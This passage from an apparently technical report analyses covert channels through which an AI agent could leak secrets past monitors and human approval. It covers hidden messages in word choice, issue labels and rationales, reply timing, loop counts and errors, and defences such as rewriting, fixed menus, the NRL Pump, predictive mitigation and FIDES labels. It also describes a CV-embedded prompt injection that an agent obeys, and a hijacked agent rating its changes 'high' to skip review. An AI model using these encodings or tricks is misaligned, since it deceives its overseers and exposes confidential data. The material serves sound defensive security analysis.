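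None of the fifteen programs hides data in a message's meaning. Data hidden in the choice among four workarounds would pass every rewriting stage, because the monitor is supposed to preserve meaning.

Metere presents the budget as the protection against unknown methods, but the scanner can deduct from it only for what it detects. The scanner looks for text that seems random or is hard to compress, and a choice between two ordinary sentences produces no such text. The theorem of Hopper and colleagues makes this a general problem. If no feasible test can distinguish a message-carrying reply from an innocent one, the scanner must deduct the same amount for both. A small deduction misses the leak, while deducting for everything each reply might contain uses up the budget on innocent replies.

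For pictures and sound, Metere lets some files skip rewriting. Trusted programs, such as a screenshot tool, can sign their output, and the monitor passes signed files unchanged. Unsigned files still go through rewriting. The signature shows where a file came from, so nobody has to judge whether a picture looks suspicious. But Metere concedes that an attacker who takes over a trusted program can have it sign anything until the program restarts. Even an uncompromised screenshot tool would record whatever page the agent had chosen to display.

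### Code and exact figures

Rewriting is least useful for the kinds of proposal many agents are built to make. Metere lists long blocks of code, carefully formatted tables and data files as legitimate material that an aggressive monitor could damage. In Python, for example, the spaces at the start of a line affect what the program does. A rewriting stage that evened out those spaces could break a patch or, worse, leave it running with a different effect. Replacing a name in the code with a synonym would also break the patch, unless the software made the same replacement everywhere.

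Tools made for a particular language can do better. An automatic formatter standardizes the layout of code without changing what it does, which removes most choices of spacing and line breaks. Other software can rename local variables by a fixed rule or sort a list of imported components. Applying all of these to an agent's patches would considerably reduce the capacity for hidden messages, but the new names would be harder for human programmers to read.

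The agent would still choose the method, the order of independent steps and which special cases to handle. No automatic rewriter for a general programming language can remove every choice that makes no difference to what the code does. Such a rewriter would reduce all equivalent programs to a single standard form, so comparing its output for any two programs would show whether they always behave alike. No program can decide this for every pair of programs, a classic result of computability theory. A maintainer who reviews the patch will find nothing wrong with the remaining choices, because either version is correct.

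Exact figures are harder to rewrite safely. If a customer asks how large a file may be, the reply needs a number, and a rewriter that changed 2,048 to "about 2,000" could make the answer wrong. Where precision doesn't matter, rounding does reduce capacity. A duration between 0 and 999 milliseconds can carry almost ten bits, but only 3.3 if the agent has to give it to the nearest tenth of a second, from 0.0 to 0.9. Version numbers, error codes and the long identifiers that programmers use for particular changes to a project can't be rounded. They often look random, and one wrong character makes them useless.

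The gate can protect these by checking them against their source. For example, the agent proposes including the maximum file size in the reply, and ordinary software looks up the number in the public manual and inserts it. The agent still decides which figure to quote, but it has no influence over the digits, just as Lampson's service has no influence over a bill that the customer computes.

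## Suggested issue labels: how many bits a proposal can carry

A reviewer may be unable to tell whether an agent's choice of words hides a message. But if the agent can only choose from a short list, the company can count the options and calculate the most information a hidden message could carry. This limit holds however the agent encodes the message and whether or not anyone detects it. In July 2026 GitHub introduced a kind of proposal that comes close to restricting the agent in this way.

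### What the agents suggest and who can see it

Sorting the issues that arrive in a busy project means adding labels such as "bug" or "documentation", setting a type, filling in fields such as priority, assigning a person and closing issues that need no work. Agents increasingly do this, and GitHub (2026) now lets them suggest these changes instead of making them. A suggestion waits in a panel on the issue until a maintainer accepts or declines it. The agent also records a short rationale in its own words and rates its confidence as high, medium or low.

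According to GitHub's *About rationale, confidence, and approvals for issues*, the default setting, "Cautious", applies high-confidence changes at once and holds the rest for approval. At "Full control", every change needs approval. GitHub calls approvals "a workflow convenience, not a security control", and warns that an agent with permission to change issues can do so directly. An agent in Agentic Workflows has no such permission, but it rates its own confidence, so at the default setting a hijacked agent could avoid review by rating every change high.

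The receiver sees less than the maintainers do. Anyone can read the labels on a public repository's issues without logging in, according to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for labels*. Logged-out visitors can also see public fields (GitHub, *Issue fields are now generally available*, 2026), though an organisation can hide fields from people outside it. But only people with at least "triage" access, a role for those who help manage issues, can list pending suggestions through GitHub's API, and a declined suggestion leaves no event in the issue's timeline. So a maintainer can decline a suggested label before the public sees it, whereas a public pull request is already visible when review begins.

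Once a change takes effect, the rationale stays on the issue behind an icon, but GitHub's documentation doesn't specify whether outsiders can open it.

GitHub's Copilot agent runs these automations only in private and internal repositories. There, the receiver would have to be someone who can read the issues but not the secret, such as a contractor. In a public repository, the suggestions would come from Agentic Workflows or a program the maintainers wrote.

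### Leakage as a better guess

Quantitative information flow is the study of how much a program's outputs reveal about its secrets. Geoffrey Smith, a computer scientist, proposed a measure for this in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009). It compares an attacker's best single guess at the secret before and after seeing the output. If the guess is right with probability V before and, on average, with probability V′ after, the min-entropy leakage is

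log₂ (V′ / V)

For example, an attacker has a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing a random four-digit PIN. If a program reveals the last digit, the chance rises to 1 in 1,000, so the program has leaked log₂ 10 bits, or about 3.3 bits.

The older measure, Shannon's mutual information, averages the reduction in uncertainty over all cases, and Smith showed that this average can be misleading. His example, adapted to a random 256-bit key, compares two programs. The first publishes the whole key if the key's last three bits are all zero, and otherwise publishes only the number 1. The second always publishes the last 33 bits. The first therefore reveals the complete key one time in eight, while the second always leaves 223 bits to guess. By mutual information they look about equally dangerous, with the first leaking about 32.2 bits and the second 33, but their min-entropy leakage is about 253 bits and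 33 bits.

By Smith's measure, a deterministic program, which always produces the same output from the same secret, leaks at most log₂ N bits if it has N distinguishable outputs. The attacker makes one best guess for each output, so there are at most N different guesses. No secret has a probability above V, so the probability that the secret is among those guesses is at most N × V. Therefore V′ is at most N × V, and the leakage is at most log₂ N bits. If all secrets are equally likely and each output is possible, the program leaks exactly log₂ N bits.

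The limit still holds when an agent picks its words partly at random, as language models usually do. Such an agent is equivalent to one that picks a deterministic program at random and then runs it. Each of those programs stays within the limit, so their average does too.

### Ten labels a day

Suppose an agent on a public repository can read a random 256-bit key. It makes ten suggestions a day, each proposing one of 16 labels for one issue, and the maintainers approve them all. These numbers are hypothetical.

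Each label carries at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits, so a day's ten labels carry at most 40 bits. The receiver could have 240 bits of the key after six days and the rest on the seventh. A receiver who can test guesses wouldn't need the seventh day, because a computer could try all 2¹⁶ = 65,536 keys that would still be possible.

If the maintainers reject half of the suggestions at random, the limit falls to an average of 20 bits a day and leaking the key takes 13 days. The agent can't predict which labels will survive, so it has to send some information more than once. The receiver can see which suggestions were rejected, because those issues stay unlabelled.

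Real maintainers reject labels that don't fit, which can slow the leak much more, even when they suspect nothing. If only two of the 16 labels are plausible for each issue, an agent that wants approval can send only one bit per suggestion, and leaking the key takes 26 days.

The count has to cover everything that the agent decides and the receiver can see. GitHub's suggestions include more than labels:

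| What the agent chooses | Options in the example | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| One label | 16 labels | 4 bits |
| Any combination of labels | 2¹⁶ combinations | 16 bits |
| Issue type | Bug, feature or task | 1.6 bits |
| Priority | 4 levels | 2 bits |
| Assignee | 8 people | 3 bits |
| Whether to close the issue | Yes or no | 1 bit |
| Which issue it duplicates | 1,000 other issues | 10 bits |

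An agent that sets one label, a type, a priority and an assignee has 16 × 3 × 4 × 8 = 1,536 options per issue, or about 10.6 bits. Ten issues a day then carry about 106 bits, and the key leaks on the third day. If the agent can instead attach any combination of the 16 labels, the labels alone can leak the key in two days.

The agent could also send information by choosing which issue to change. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) limits this for workflows that close or update issues. By default, the software acts only on the issue that started the job and ignores any other issue number the agent supplies. A maintainer can lift this restriction, and a free choice among 1,000 open issues would then add about ten bits to each change.

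### The explanation beside the label

The rationale can carry far more information than the label it explains. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon estimated that ordinary English carries roughly 0.6 to 1.3 bits per letter when the reader knows the preceding hundred letters. He had people guess a text letter by letter and counted their guesses, since a letter adds less information the more predictable it is from what came before.

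At one bit per character, a 300-character rationale carries about 300 bits, so it could hold the whole key at once. GitHub's real limit appears to be slightly lower. *Add optional rationale parameter to update_issue_type tool* (alondahari, 2026), a change made to GitHub's MCP server, allows 280 characters for explaining an issue's type. *Add per-label is_suggestion and rationale to issue_write* (iulia-b, 2026), a draft, sets the same limit for each label. By the same estimate, 280 characters are still enough for the key.

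The estimate is rough. At 0.6 bits per character, 300 characters carry only 180 bits, so the agent would need two rationales. It might need several, because a rationale also has to suit the issue and the label, which leaves fewer choices than English in general. But Shannon's figure applies to text that reads like ordinary English. If nobody reads the rationales, the agent can write out the key in 64 characters of hexadecimal, a common notation for keys.

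Rewriting the rationale would remove some of this capacity, but a maintainer can also omit the rationale entirely. GitHub's *Managing rationale, confidence, and approvals for issues* describes a setting for Agentic Workflows that drops both the rationale and the confidence level from a given type of change, which leaves the agent with something close to choosing from a fixed list.

Dropping the rationale makes review harder, though. The maintainer sees only a proposed label, much as Hossain's volunteers saw only a short description on the conventional approval screen. A label is still easier to check than a file transfer, because the maintainer can read the issue and judge the label directly. Showing the rationale only to maintainers would be better. GitHub already limits the list of pending suggestions to them, but the rationale would also have to stay private after approval.

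### Slow channels and short secrets

Forty bits a day is extremely slow by the standards the US government once applied to covert channels. The Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), often called the Orange Book, classed channels above 100 bits per second as high-bandwidth, because many older computer terminals ran at about that speed. It considered channels below one bit per second acceptable in most settings. It also recommended that systems be able, where possible, to record the use of any channel faster than one bit in ten seconds.

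The labels in the example carry one bit every 36 minutes. That is 2,160 times slower than the rate the Orange Book considered usually acceptable, and 216 times slower than the rate at which it called for records, yet the company still loses its key within a week. The thresholds don't strictly apply here, because they were meant for covert channels and a label is a legitimate one. But a company that used them as a rule of thumb would wrongly conclude that the labels were safe.

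Ira Moskowitz and Myong Kang of the US Naval Research Laboratory pointed out in *Covert Channels — Here to Stay?* (1994) that even a channel with zero capacity can deliver a short message, because capacity is a long-run average. If a channel's first bit takes one second and each further bit takes twice as long as the one before, its average speed falls towards zero as the message gets longer, so its capacity is zero. But the first ten bits arrive in 1,023 seconds, or about 17 minutes.

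They proposed adding a small message criterion to the analysis of capacity. The designer specifies how long a message the system may leak, in what time and with what accuracy, and then checks whether the channel stays within those limits. The answer depends on the secret as well as the channel:

| Secret | Size | At 40 bits a day | At 20 bits a day | At 10 bits a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an unfixed security flaw exists | 1 bit | First label | First approved label | First label |
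| Which of 1,000 customers is affected | 10 bits | 3 labels | About half a day | 1 day |
| A random key | 256 bits | 7 days | 13 days | 26 days |
| A megabyte of source code | 8 million bits | About 550 years | About 1,100 years | About 2,200 years |

The middle rate applies if maintainers reject half the labels at random, and the lowest applies if only two labels are plausible for each issue.

By this criterion, the company could protect a key without changing the labels, by replacing the key every day. The receiver would then get at most 40 bits of any one key and still have to guess the other 216. Bits from different days don't add up because each new key is unrelated to the last. Automatic expiry therefore protects a key better than a fairly drastic cut in the agent's options would.

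A company can't replace a secret fact every day. If the secret is whether a flaw exists, one label can reveal it, so the channel would be safe only if it carried almost nothing for as long as the secret mattered. Schroeder de Witt's objection to bit limits applies here because a capable agent could use its first label to leak the most damaging fact it knows.

### Measuring the flow inside the model

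Counting an agent's outputs gives only the most it could have leaked. The count is 40 bits for ten labeled issues, whether the agent is honest or hijacked. To estimate the actual leak, software would have to measure how much the private material influenced each label.

*GIF* (Geometric Information Flow; Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring each passage in the prompt by its influence on a particular output. This addresses a weakness of secrecy labels. Any word a language model reads may influence any word it writes, so cautious software that relies on labels ends up marking nearly everything as private.

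A language model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. GIF measures how much small random changes to the embeddings of one passage would shift the probabilities of the next token if the rest of the prompt stayed the same. It defines the flow from that passage as the mutual information between the random change and the token the model generates, which is how much someone who saw the token could learn about the change. If the probabilities don't shift, the flow is zero.

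Calculating this exactly is infeasible for a large model. Štorek and colleagues therefore replace the model, in the immediate neighbourhood of the prompt, with a simpler channel that responds in proportion to the change and adds random noise. The information this channel carries has a formula:

½ log det (I + τM)

Here τ sets the size of the random changes, and the matrix M measures how sensitive the next token's probabilities are to a change in each direction. I is the identity matrix, and the determinant, det, combines all the directions into one number.

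In one example, an agent screens job applicants against an employer's criteria. One CV contains a hidden instruction to recommend the candidate at a salary of $200,000, and the agent obeys. Of the information flowing into the recommendation, GIF attributes 82 bits to the hidden instruction, 27 to the employer's criteria and 16 to everything else. Software could flag the recommendation because the applicant's text influenced it more than the employer's criteria did.

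Štorek and colleagues proved that GIF is "locally sound", meaning that the true flow never exceeds the score by more than an error that shrinks faster than τ as τ approaches zero. The proof checker Lean verified the mathematics. The proof assumes that the model responds almost linearly to small enough changes, a common assumption in this kind of analysis.

The theorem applies only locally. It covers tiny changes to the embeddings in one fixed prompt, while replacing one secret key with another is a large jump to different tokens. Suppose a tampered agent suggests "bug" if the key is an even number and "question" if it is odd. Tiny changes around the actual key may hardly affect this choice, so the score could be close to zero even though the label reveals one bit of the key. This wouldn't contradict the theorem, which doesn't compare one key with another. Štorek and colleagues state this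 restriction in their definitions and add that the Lean proof doesn't verify any deployed model.

GIF's bits also differ from those in the labels example because they measure how visible random changes of a chosen size are in the output. Larger changes give a higher score, so the 82 bits don't mean that a reader of the recommendation learns 82 bits about the CV. One label from a list of 16 reveals at most four bits, however high the GIF score.

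The experimental results are encouraging, but for a different purpose. Štorek and colleagues tested GIF with six open-weight models on three sets of tasks that involved prompt injections and privacy leaks. GIF alone caught nearly all the harmful flows but also raised false alarms, so they added a small language model to judge the flagged passages. The combination was at least as accurate as GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, and the judging cost as little as 1/81 as much. Scores from a small model also worked for models up to 200 times larger, which could help companies that can't inspect their supplier's model internally.

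These tasks mostly concern text that visibly shapes what the agent does or discloses, so they provide little evidence about an agent that deliberately encodes a key in its choice of labels. A company could use GIF to pick out the drafts that most need review, but only the number of outputs limits how much a hostile agent can send.

### What a fixed menu costs

The company can limit the help page in the same way by replacing free text with standard replies. If the agent chooses from 16 replies, each choice carries at most four bits. With 1,024 replies, each choice carries at most ten bits, so a menu 64 times as long has only two and a half times the capacity. A 2,000-character reply in free text carries about 2,000 bits, at one bit per character. A fixed menu can therefore be fairly long and still carry far less than free text.

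The greater drawback is that people have to write the replies in advance, from public documents, and keep them up to date. A menu handles common questions well, but the company loses the agent's help on the questions where reading the private files is most useful. For example, if a customer's export breaks because of a bug nobody has seen before, the agent may find the cause in the private source code, but it can only pick the nearest standard reply or tell the customer that someone will look into it.

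Limiting the agent to a menu does much less harm to issue sorting, because maintainers want a label from a short list anyway. But the agent may not need any secrets for this task, since it can usually label a public bug report after reading the report and the public code. Removing its access to private files is safer than any menu and makes it no less useful. It then can't leak those files through labels or explanations, so maintainers can keep the explanations.

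Some sorting does require private data, such as checking whether a report matches a flaw in the internal bug list. A public "known issue" label then reveals the match by design. The company has to decide whether it wants outsiders to know about the match, and counting bits can't settle that. If it wants to keep the match private, it can put the answer in a field that only members can see.

A menu also stays fixed only if the agent has no other way to publish text. GitHub's specification requires the software to check that a label exists in the repository before applying it, so the agent can't invent label names that contain a message. But GitHub's programming interface accepts text and numbers as well as listed options for an issue's fields, and a text field can carry as much as a comment of the same length. In Agentic Workflows, an agent that closes an issue must by default supply a closing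 comment, although the maintainer can switch comments off. Every workflow also lets the agent leave a completion message in the job's output. Maintainers can't disable this, and signed-in visitors to a public repository can normally read that output. A maintainer who limits every suggestion to one of 16 labels still has to deal with that message and with the time at which each label appears.

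## The NRL Pump and predictive mitigation: leaks through timing

The timing of a reply can leak a secret even if its text is harmless. If one reply an hour appears on the help page and the agent can choose the minute, that choice can carry up to log₂ 60, or 5.9, bits, compared with 4 bits for a label from a list of 16. The number and order of replies can also carry information. An agent that answers between zero and ten questions a day can convey up to log₂ 11, or 3.5, bits by how many it answers. If it always answers ten, their order can carry up to 21.8 bits, because there are 3,628,800 possible orders.

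Lampson's remedy was to have the operating system slow a program down as much as necessary. In *A Comment on the Confinement Problem* (1975), Steven Lipner considered what that would involve.

### Lipner's virtual time

In Lampson's leak 6, one program signals to another by changing the speed of the machine they share. The receiving program has to measure time, which it can do by reading a clock or counting the instructions it has executed, according to lecture slides from UT Austin on Lipner's comment. Lipner's remedy, according to Purdue University's *Information Flow, Confinement & Covert Channels*, was to show each program only a virtual time that depends on its own activity. A program's clock would stop whenever another program was using the processor, so the program couldn't detect a slowdown.

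Lipner wasn't sure this could work, because users can also tell time outside the system. Someone with a wristwatch can see that a job took longer than usual. On the help page, the receiver is outside the company's machines. The company can't control the receiver's clock, so it has to control when the replies leave.

That control has a high overhead. If a secret must not affect when a job finishes, fast jobs have to wait as long as slow ones, or each program needs a fixed share of the machine that no other program can use, even when that share is idle. Lipner concluded that closing the covert channel imposes a "direct and unreasonable performance penalty" (quoted in Hook 2007, *Confinement*). He expected storage and legitimate channels to be closable with little overhead, which isn't true of a reply in free text.

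### A one-way link that has to answer

The US Naval Research Laboratory (NRL) looked for a less burdensome remedy. In 1993 Myong Kang and Ira Moskowitz, who proposed the small message criterion a year later, introduced a device called the Pump. They wanted to copy data from a low-security database ("Low") to a high-security one ("High") without letting anything flow back. *Design and Assurance Strategy for the NRL Pump* (Kang, Moore and Moskowitz, 1997) describes the version for networks.

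A one-way cable would satisfy the rule, but Low could not confirm that a message had arrived. After a crash, it could not determine which messages to resend. High therefore has to acknowledge each message. Even if the acknowledgement contains only the word "received", a hostile program in High may still control when it is sent. If the program waits one second for a 0 and two seconds for a 1, each acknowledgement leaks one bit to Low.

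The Pump is a separate box between the two networks. It stores each message from Low in a buffer that survives a power cut, acknowledges the message itself and forwards it to High later. High's acknowledgement stops at the Pump. If the Pump always acknowledged at once, the timing of its acknowledgements would reveal nothing as long as the buffer had room. But if High accepted messages more slowly than Low sent them, the buffer would fill up and Low would have to wait until High took the next message, so the program in High would again control how long Low waited.

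To avoid this, the Pump slows Low down before the buffer fills. It keeps a moving average of High's recent acknowledgement times and delays each acknowledgement to Low by a random amount based on that average. Low then sends at about the speed High can handle, and the link loses little or no throughput.

The average also weakens the signal. Suppose it covers the last 30 acknowledgements. If High delays one by an extra three seconds, the average rises by only 0.1 seconds, which is hard to detect among the random delays. To raise the average by the full three seconds, High has to delay 30 in a row by that much, so it can send roughly one clear signal in the time it could otherwise have sent 30.

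*The Pump*, a talk by Kang, Moskowitz and Chincheck, lists among the design requirements that security must not reduce the data rate and that the covert channel should be as small as possible "without compromising performance". The laboratory finished a hardware version in January 2004, and about 60 were in use at the time of the talk.

Some leakage remains because High still influences the average. *Characterizing the Efficacy of the NRL Network Pump* (2011) gives an upper bound on this leakage for certain situations and describes a method for sending data through the Pump. If the random delays have a maximum length, the method sends data at a rate above zero, so a patient sender can get any amount through. If the delays have no maximum, the rate is zero and the method can deliver only a finite number of bits, though that may still be too many under the small message criterion.

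The Pump's features also create new channels. Jerome Saltzer had pointed out in October 1975, in *A Note on Lipner's Comment on the Confinement Problem*, that one of the rules Lipner recommended could open a channel while closing others. The Pump notifies Low when a connection fails, so a program in High can signal by breaking the connection. Kang, Moore and Moskowitz respond by enforcing a minimum time before anyone can reconnect, and by recording connections that fail often. They estimate that at worst this channel carries about one bit per connection in each such interval, and they expect the records to expose anyone who uses it often.

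The Pump could handle the questions sent to the help page. Its buffer, not the agent, would acknowledge that each question had arrived. The Pump couldn't handle the replies, because it suits only applications that need little more than an acknowledgement in return.

### Why random delay only postpones a leak

In *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* (1992), Proctor and Neumann of SRI International objected to the general practice of making covert channels slower or noisier, because the leak is "postponed but not prevented". They described a channel that delivers one yes-or-no answer about every 17 minutes and is wrong a quarter of the time. If the sender keeps repeating the answer, the receiver can believe whichever version arrives more often and be 99% confident in it after about five hours.

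Repetition works because the random errors cancel out while the signal stays the same. An agent that posts on the help page for months has many chances to repeat itself. Random delay therefore reduces the bits leaked per reply, but the total still grows in proportion to the number of replies.

### Releasing outputs on a predicted schedule

Zhang, Askarov and Myers point out in *Predictive Mitigation of Timing Channels for Interactive Systems* that the time of an event can in principle carry unlimited information, because a sender can use ever finer differences in time. A schedule that releases outputs only at certain times removes most of these possibilities. In *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels*, Askarov, Zhang and Myers (2010) developed a way to schedule outputs without knowing anything about the program that produces them. They showed that this method can keep the leak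 below any chosen limit, though it reduces performance.

Software called a mitigator buffers the outputs and predicts when each one should leave. If an output is ready early, it waits for its scheduled time. Anyone who knows the schedule could have predicted that time, so it reveals only that the output was ready.

If nothing is ready when a slot comes, the prediction fails and the receiver can see the gap. The mitigator then starts a new epoch, a period with its own schedule that lasts until the next failed prediction. In the simplest version, each new schedule has twice the interval of the one before, so a program that keeps missing its slots gets fewer and fewer chances to send.

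Myers, Zhang and Askarov, in *New methods for controlling timing channels*, derive the limit by counting what the receiver could see. Within one epoch, the only unknown is how many outputs left on time before the miss. If at most M outputs can leave in the whole period, this number is between 0 and M, which gives M + 1 possibilities. A history of N epochs therefore has at most (M + 1)ᴺ forms, and the leak is at most

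N × log₂ (M + 1) bits

If the interval doubles after every miss, the number of epochs grows only with the logarithm of the total time T. If the interval starts at one hour, the first ten misses take at least 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 hours. M grows in proportion to T, so the overall limit grows with (log T)².

The limit holds only if the receiver sees the program's timing solely through the mitigator, and not, for example, by measuring the load on the same machine. The rules for choosing schedules must also not depend on secrets. The (log T)² growth further requires that misses slow the schedule down as quickly as doubling does. The limit covers only timing, so the company has to add the bits contained in the outputs themselves.

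For the help page, suppose the schedule starts with one reply an hour. The table compares this with an agent that can choose the minute of each hourly reply:

| Period | Free choice of minute | Schedule that doubles after each miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 142 bits | 23 bits |
| 30 days | 4,253 bits | 95 bits |
| 1 year | 51,744 bits | 183 bits |
| 10 years | 517,444 bits | 279 bits |

Both columns give upper limits. After a year on the schedule, the receiver would still be missing at least 73 bits of a 256-bit key. But a single gap in the first few hours could reveal whether the company has an unfixed flaw.

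This makes customers wait longer. After ten misses, the next slot is 1,024 hours away, or about six weeks. An agent that used the channel heavily would soon make the help page useless. Employees would notice, but an attacker might want to make the page useless. Myers and colleagues allow the mitigator to switch to a faster schedule if outputs pile up and there haven't been too many misses. Each switch starts another epoch, which adds to the possible leak.

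They tested the method by placing a mitigator between real web applications and their users. For a university department's home page, one version added about 30% to response times and limited the leak to under 850 bits for 100,000 requests. For the department's webmail, the limit was 300 bits for 100,000 requests and 450 bits for 32 million, which is about one request per second for a year. These figures are calculated upper limits, so an actual attacker might have learned less.

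A low total can still leave particular secrets exposed. In *Tail Victims in Termination Timing Channel Defenses beyond Cryptographic Kernels*, Wei, Harris and colleagues used loading time to guess which of 200 websites a browser was loading. With predictive mitigation, the right site was among the attacker's first three guesses only 10.7% of the time on average. For nearly 9% of the sites, however, the attacker succeeded more than 90% of the time. The defence also made some secrets easier to identify. The worst cases had running times near the point where the predicted time doubles, presumably because they sometimes finished before it and sometimes after.

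This is consistent with the limit, since picking one site out of 200 takes only 7.6 bits, but it means a company can't tell from the total which of its secrets are safe. Random delay was no more dependable in the same study. One setting reduced the attacker's success from 56.5% to 17% for a program that analyses networks, but the attacker still identified 41.5% of the websites with the same setting.

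### A daily batch, and the reviewer's delay

On the help page, the company can avoid all missed predictions because it can always post something. Suppose its software posts exactly ten replies at five o'clock every day, to the ten questions that have waited longest, in the order they arrived. If the agent hasn't drafted a reply to one of them, or the employee has rejected the draft, the software posts a standard reply instead. The time, number and order of the replies then don't depend on the secrets, so they carry zero bits. The receiver may still see which questions got the standard reply, which can reveal up to one bit per question. Those bits should be counted as part of what the words can carry.

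The number doesn't have to be ten every day. Myers and colleagues let later versions of their schedules depend on public information, such as when a request came in. The company could post as many replies as there were questions the day before, since anyone can count those. Then it wouldn't have to invent filler on quiet days. Filler would be more of a nuisance on an issue tracker, where most issues need no comment.

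With a daily batch, customers whose questions arrive evenly through the day would wait twelve hours on average. An hourly batch would reduce that to half an hour without leaking anything more, provided that every batch is sent complete and on time. But the employee would have to finish each review within the hour, and a batch delayed by unusually long drafts from the agent would reopen the timing channel. Sending each batch a day after its drafts are due would give the employee extra time to review them.

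Without a schedule, the effect of human review depends on how the employee works. Someone who reviews the whole queue at set times, and publishes nothing until the end, hides the difference between a draft from 9:04 and one from 9:51. An employee who reviews each draft when an alert arrives passes on the agent's timing with only slight variation. Hossain's volunteers typically decided in well under a minute, which would do little to hide which one-minute slot the agent chose.

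A longer random delay reduces the leak but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose the employee takes a random time between zero and nine minutes. If the agent submits its draft only at one of six times in the hour, ten minutes apart, the receiver can always tell which one it chose. The timing still carries log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits, down from 5.9. The Pump has the same problem when its random delays have a maximum.

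The delay may also depend on the draft. A long reply takes longer to read, so an agent can influence the employee's timing as well as its own. The employee may cause a leak even if the agent is honest. If drafts that touch on the unfixed flaw go to the legal department first, they come out a day late, and a stranger who asks about several components can guess which one has the flaw. A fixed schedule prevents this too, as long as a standard reply goes out in place of any late draft.

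An automatic gate hides the agent's timing even less. In GitHub's workflows, unless the maintainer adds a reviewer, the time a comment is posted roughly reflects how long the agent ran.

None of this gives a leak rate for a real approval queue. Myers and colleagues measured web servers, and Wei and colleagues measured browsers, databases and similar programs, where no person had to approve each output. The timing differences they measured were also much smaller than the minutes or hours a person adds. A company could estimate the rate for its own queue by recording when the agent submits each draft and when the reply appears, then calculating the mutual information between the two sets of times. That would show how much information about the agent's timing survives review, but not whether any agent has used it to send a message.

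### Loops and errors in CaMeL-style agents

An agent can also signal through how often it repeats a step or whether a step fails. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) discusses both channels in CaMeL, a design in which one model plans the work, another reads untrusted text, and ordinary software checks the data in every action. The checks cover what each action contains, so they can miss information in the pattern of actions.

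Suppose a plan sends one web request for each customer affected by a flaw. The requests are identical and contain nothing private, but anyone who sees the server's log can count them and learn how many customers are affected. Tallam and Miller propose three remedies: a cap on the number of repetitions, a single bulk request, and a strict mode that starts whenever the length of a loop depends on a secret. A cap of ten still allows eleven possible counts, which can leak up to about 3.5 bits. A bulk request hides the number only if its size doesn't reveal it. Strict mode blocks actions that change something, or asks the user to confirm them, so it covers these requests only if the software treats a web request as one of those actions.

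An error can leak one bit per run if a step fails only when the secret meets some condition. The failure may be visible because the proposals that should have followed never appear. Tallam and Miller recommend that the software treat a failure as an ordinary result and continue with the same steps and timing as after a success. An agent that submits proposals would then need something to propose in either case, as in the daily batch. Otherwise, an agent that can retry can repeat the signal.

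To limit timing leaks, they suggest taking precise clocks away from untrusted code or making them less accurate, but Lipner's objection applies when the receiver is a person outside. They also suggest padding each sensitive operation to the longest time it could take, and running tools in a fixed order at fixed intervals. Cryptographic software can use padding because its longest running time is short and known in advance. Wei and colleagues found that padding greatly slows general programs. A model's answer may take seconds or minutes, so the company would have to set a cutoff and substitute a standard result for anything slower.

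Tallam and Miller base their argument on earlier attacks on processors and cryptographic software, and report no measurements of these channels in CaMeL. Their strict mode also requires the software to identify which loops a secret controls. It can do this only if the secret's label stays attached to every value the agent computes from the secret, including a simple count.

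## FIDES in GitHub Copilot: tracking who may read what the agent writes

Software can keep a secret from controlling a loop or reaching a public page only if it can tell which values came from the secret. Information-flow control, the general method for this, attaches labels to data, copies them to whatever an agent derives from the data, and checks them before each action. Dorothy Denning set out the mathematics in 1976. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to AI agents in a Microsoft design called FIDES. In 2026 Microsoft and GitHub made FIDES available for trial in GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs on the command line.

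### Alex, Priya and Marco

A FIDES label has a confidentiality part, which lists who may read the data, and an integrity part, which records whether the data came from a trusted source. When an agent combines data from several sources, FIDES labels the result as readable only by people who may read every source, and as trusted only if every source was trusted.

Microsoft gives the example of Alex, who asks an agent to deal with some unanswered email. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales figures. Marco has also written, and he is curious about the figures but isn't allowed to see them yet. Alex and Priya may read Priya's email, and Alex and Marco may read Marco's. Once the agent has read both, whatever it writes has the label

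{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

To be safe, FIDES labels a language model's output as if the model had used everything in its context, the text it has been given so far. Before each action, ordinary software compares the label with the recipients. The label doesn't include Marco, so the software blocks the reply to him or asks Alex to decide. If Priya had copied Marco in on her email, the label would be {Alex, Marco} and the agent could reply to him without asking.

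This check doesn't depend on the reply's wording. The reply would have the label {Alex} whether it quoted the sales figures, hid them in its choice of synonyms or only suggested lunch. Hopper and colleagues proved that no feasible test can tell well-hidden messages from innocent ones, but FIDES stops both, so it doesn't need to tell them apart. It can also check a patch or a table of exact figures, which a rewriting filter might damage.

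In the Copilot trial, the software keeps one label for the agent's whole context, updates it after every tool result and attaches it to the next tool call. GitHub's MCP server supplies the labels. It marks material from public repositories as public and untrusted, and material from private ones as private and trusted. An agent whose context is both untrusted and private can't post publicly on its own. This restriction would have stopped the attack that Invariant Labs demonstrated in 2025.

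The trial requires users to switch on an experimental setting, and its checks cover only some of the tools on GitHub's server and none on other servers. "Private" is also a much coarser label than a list of readers, and on its own it would leave the same gap between private repositories that GitHub's workflows have.

### What the agent can still publish

As an agent reads more, the list of people who may read its output can only stay the same or shrink. Suppose the help-page agent opens a source file that 40 engineers may read, then a contract that five people may read, including two of those engineers. Only those two may now read its draft, so the draft can't go on the help page, which is open to everyone. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) proves that no further reading can lift such a block. The draft needs an exception even if it only tells the customer to restart the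 program.

FIDES reduces this problem by controlling what enters the context of the planner, the model that chooses the actions. If a tool returns data with a stricter label than the planner's context, the software can store the data in a variable and give the planner only the variable's name. For example, if a user asks the planner to forward three emails to a colleague, it can fetch them and send the variable "#read_emails_0" without having their text in its context. The software still checks the emails' label before sending them, but the planner's later actions don't inherit that label.

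The planner doesn't see the emails, so FIDES uses a second, quarantined model to summarise them. This model can read the variable containing the emails but has no tools. FIDES stores the summary in a new variable with the same label as the emails. An instruction hidden in an email might corrupt the summary, but it can't make the planner do anything.

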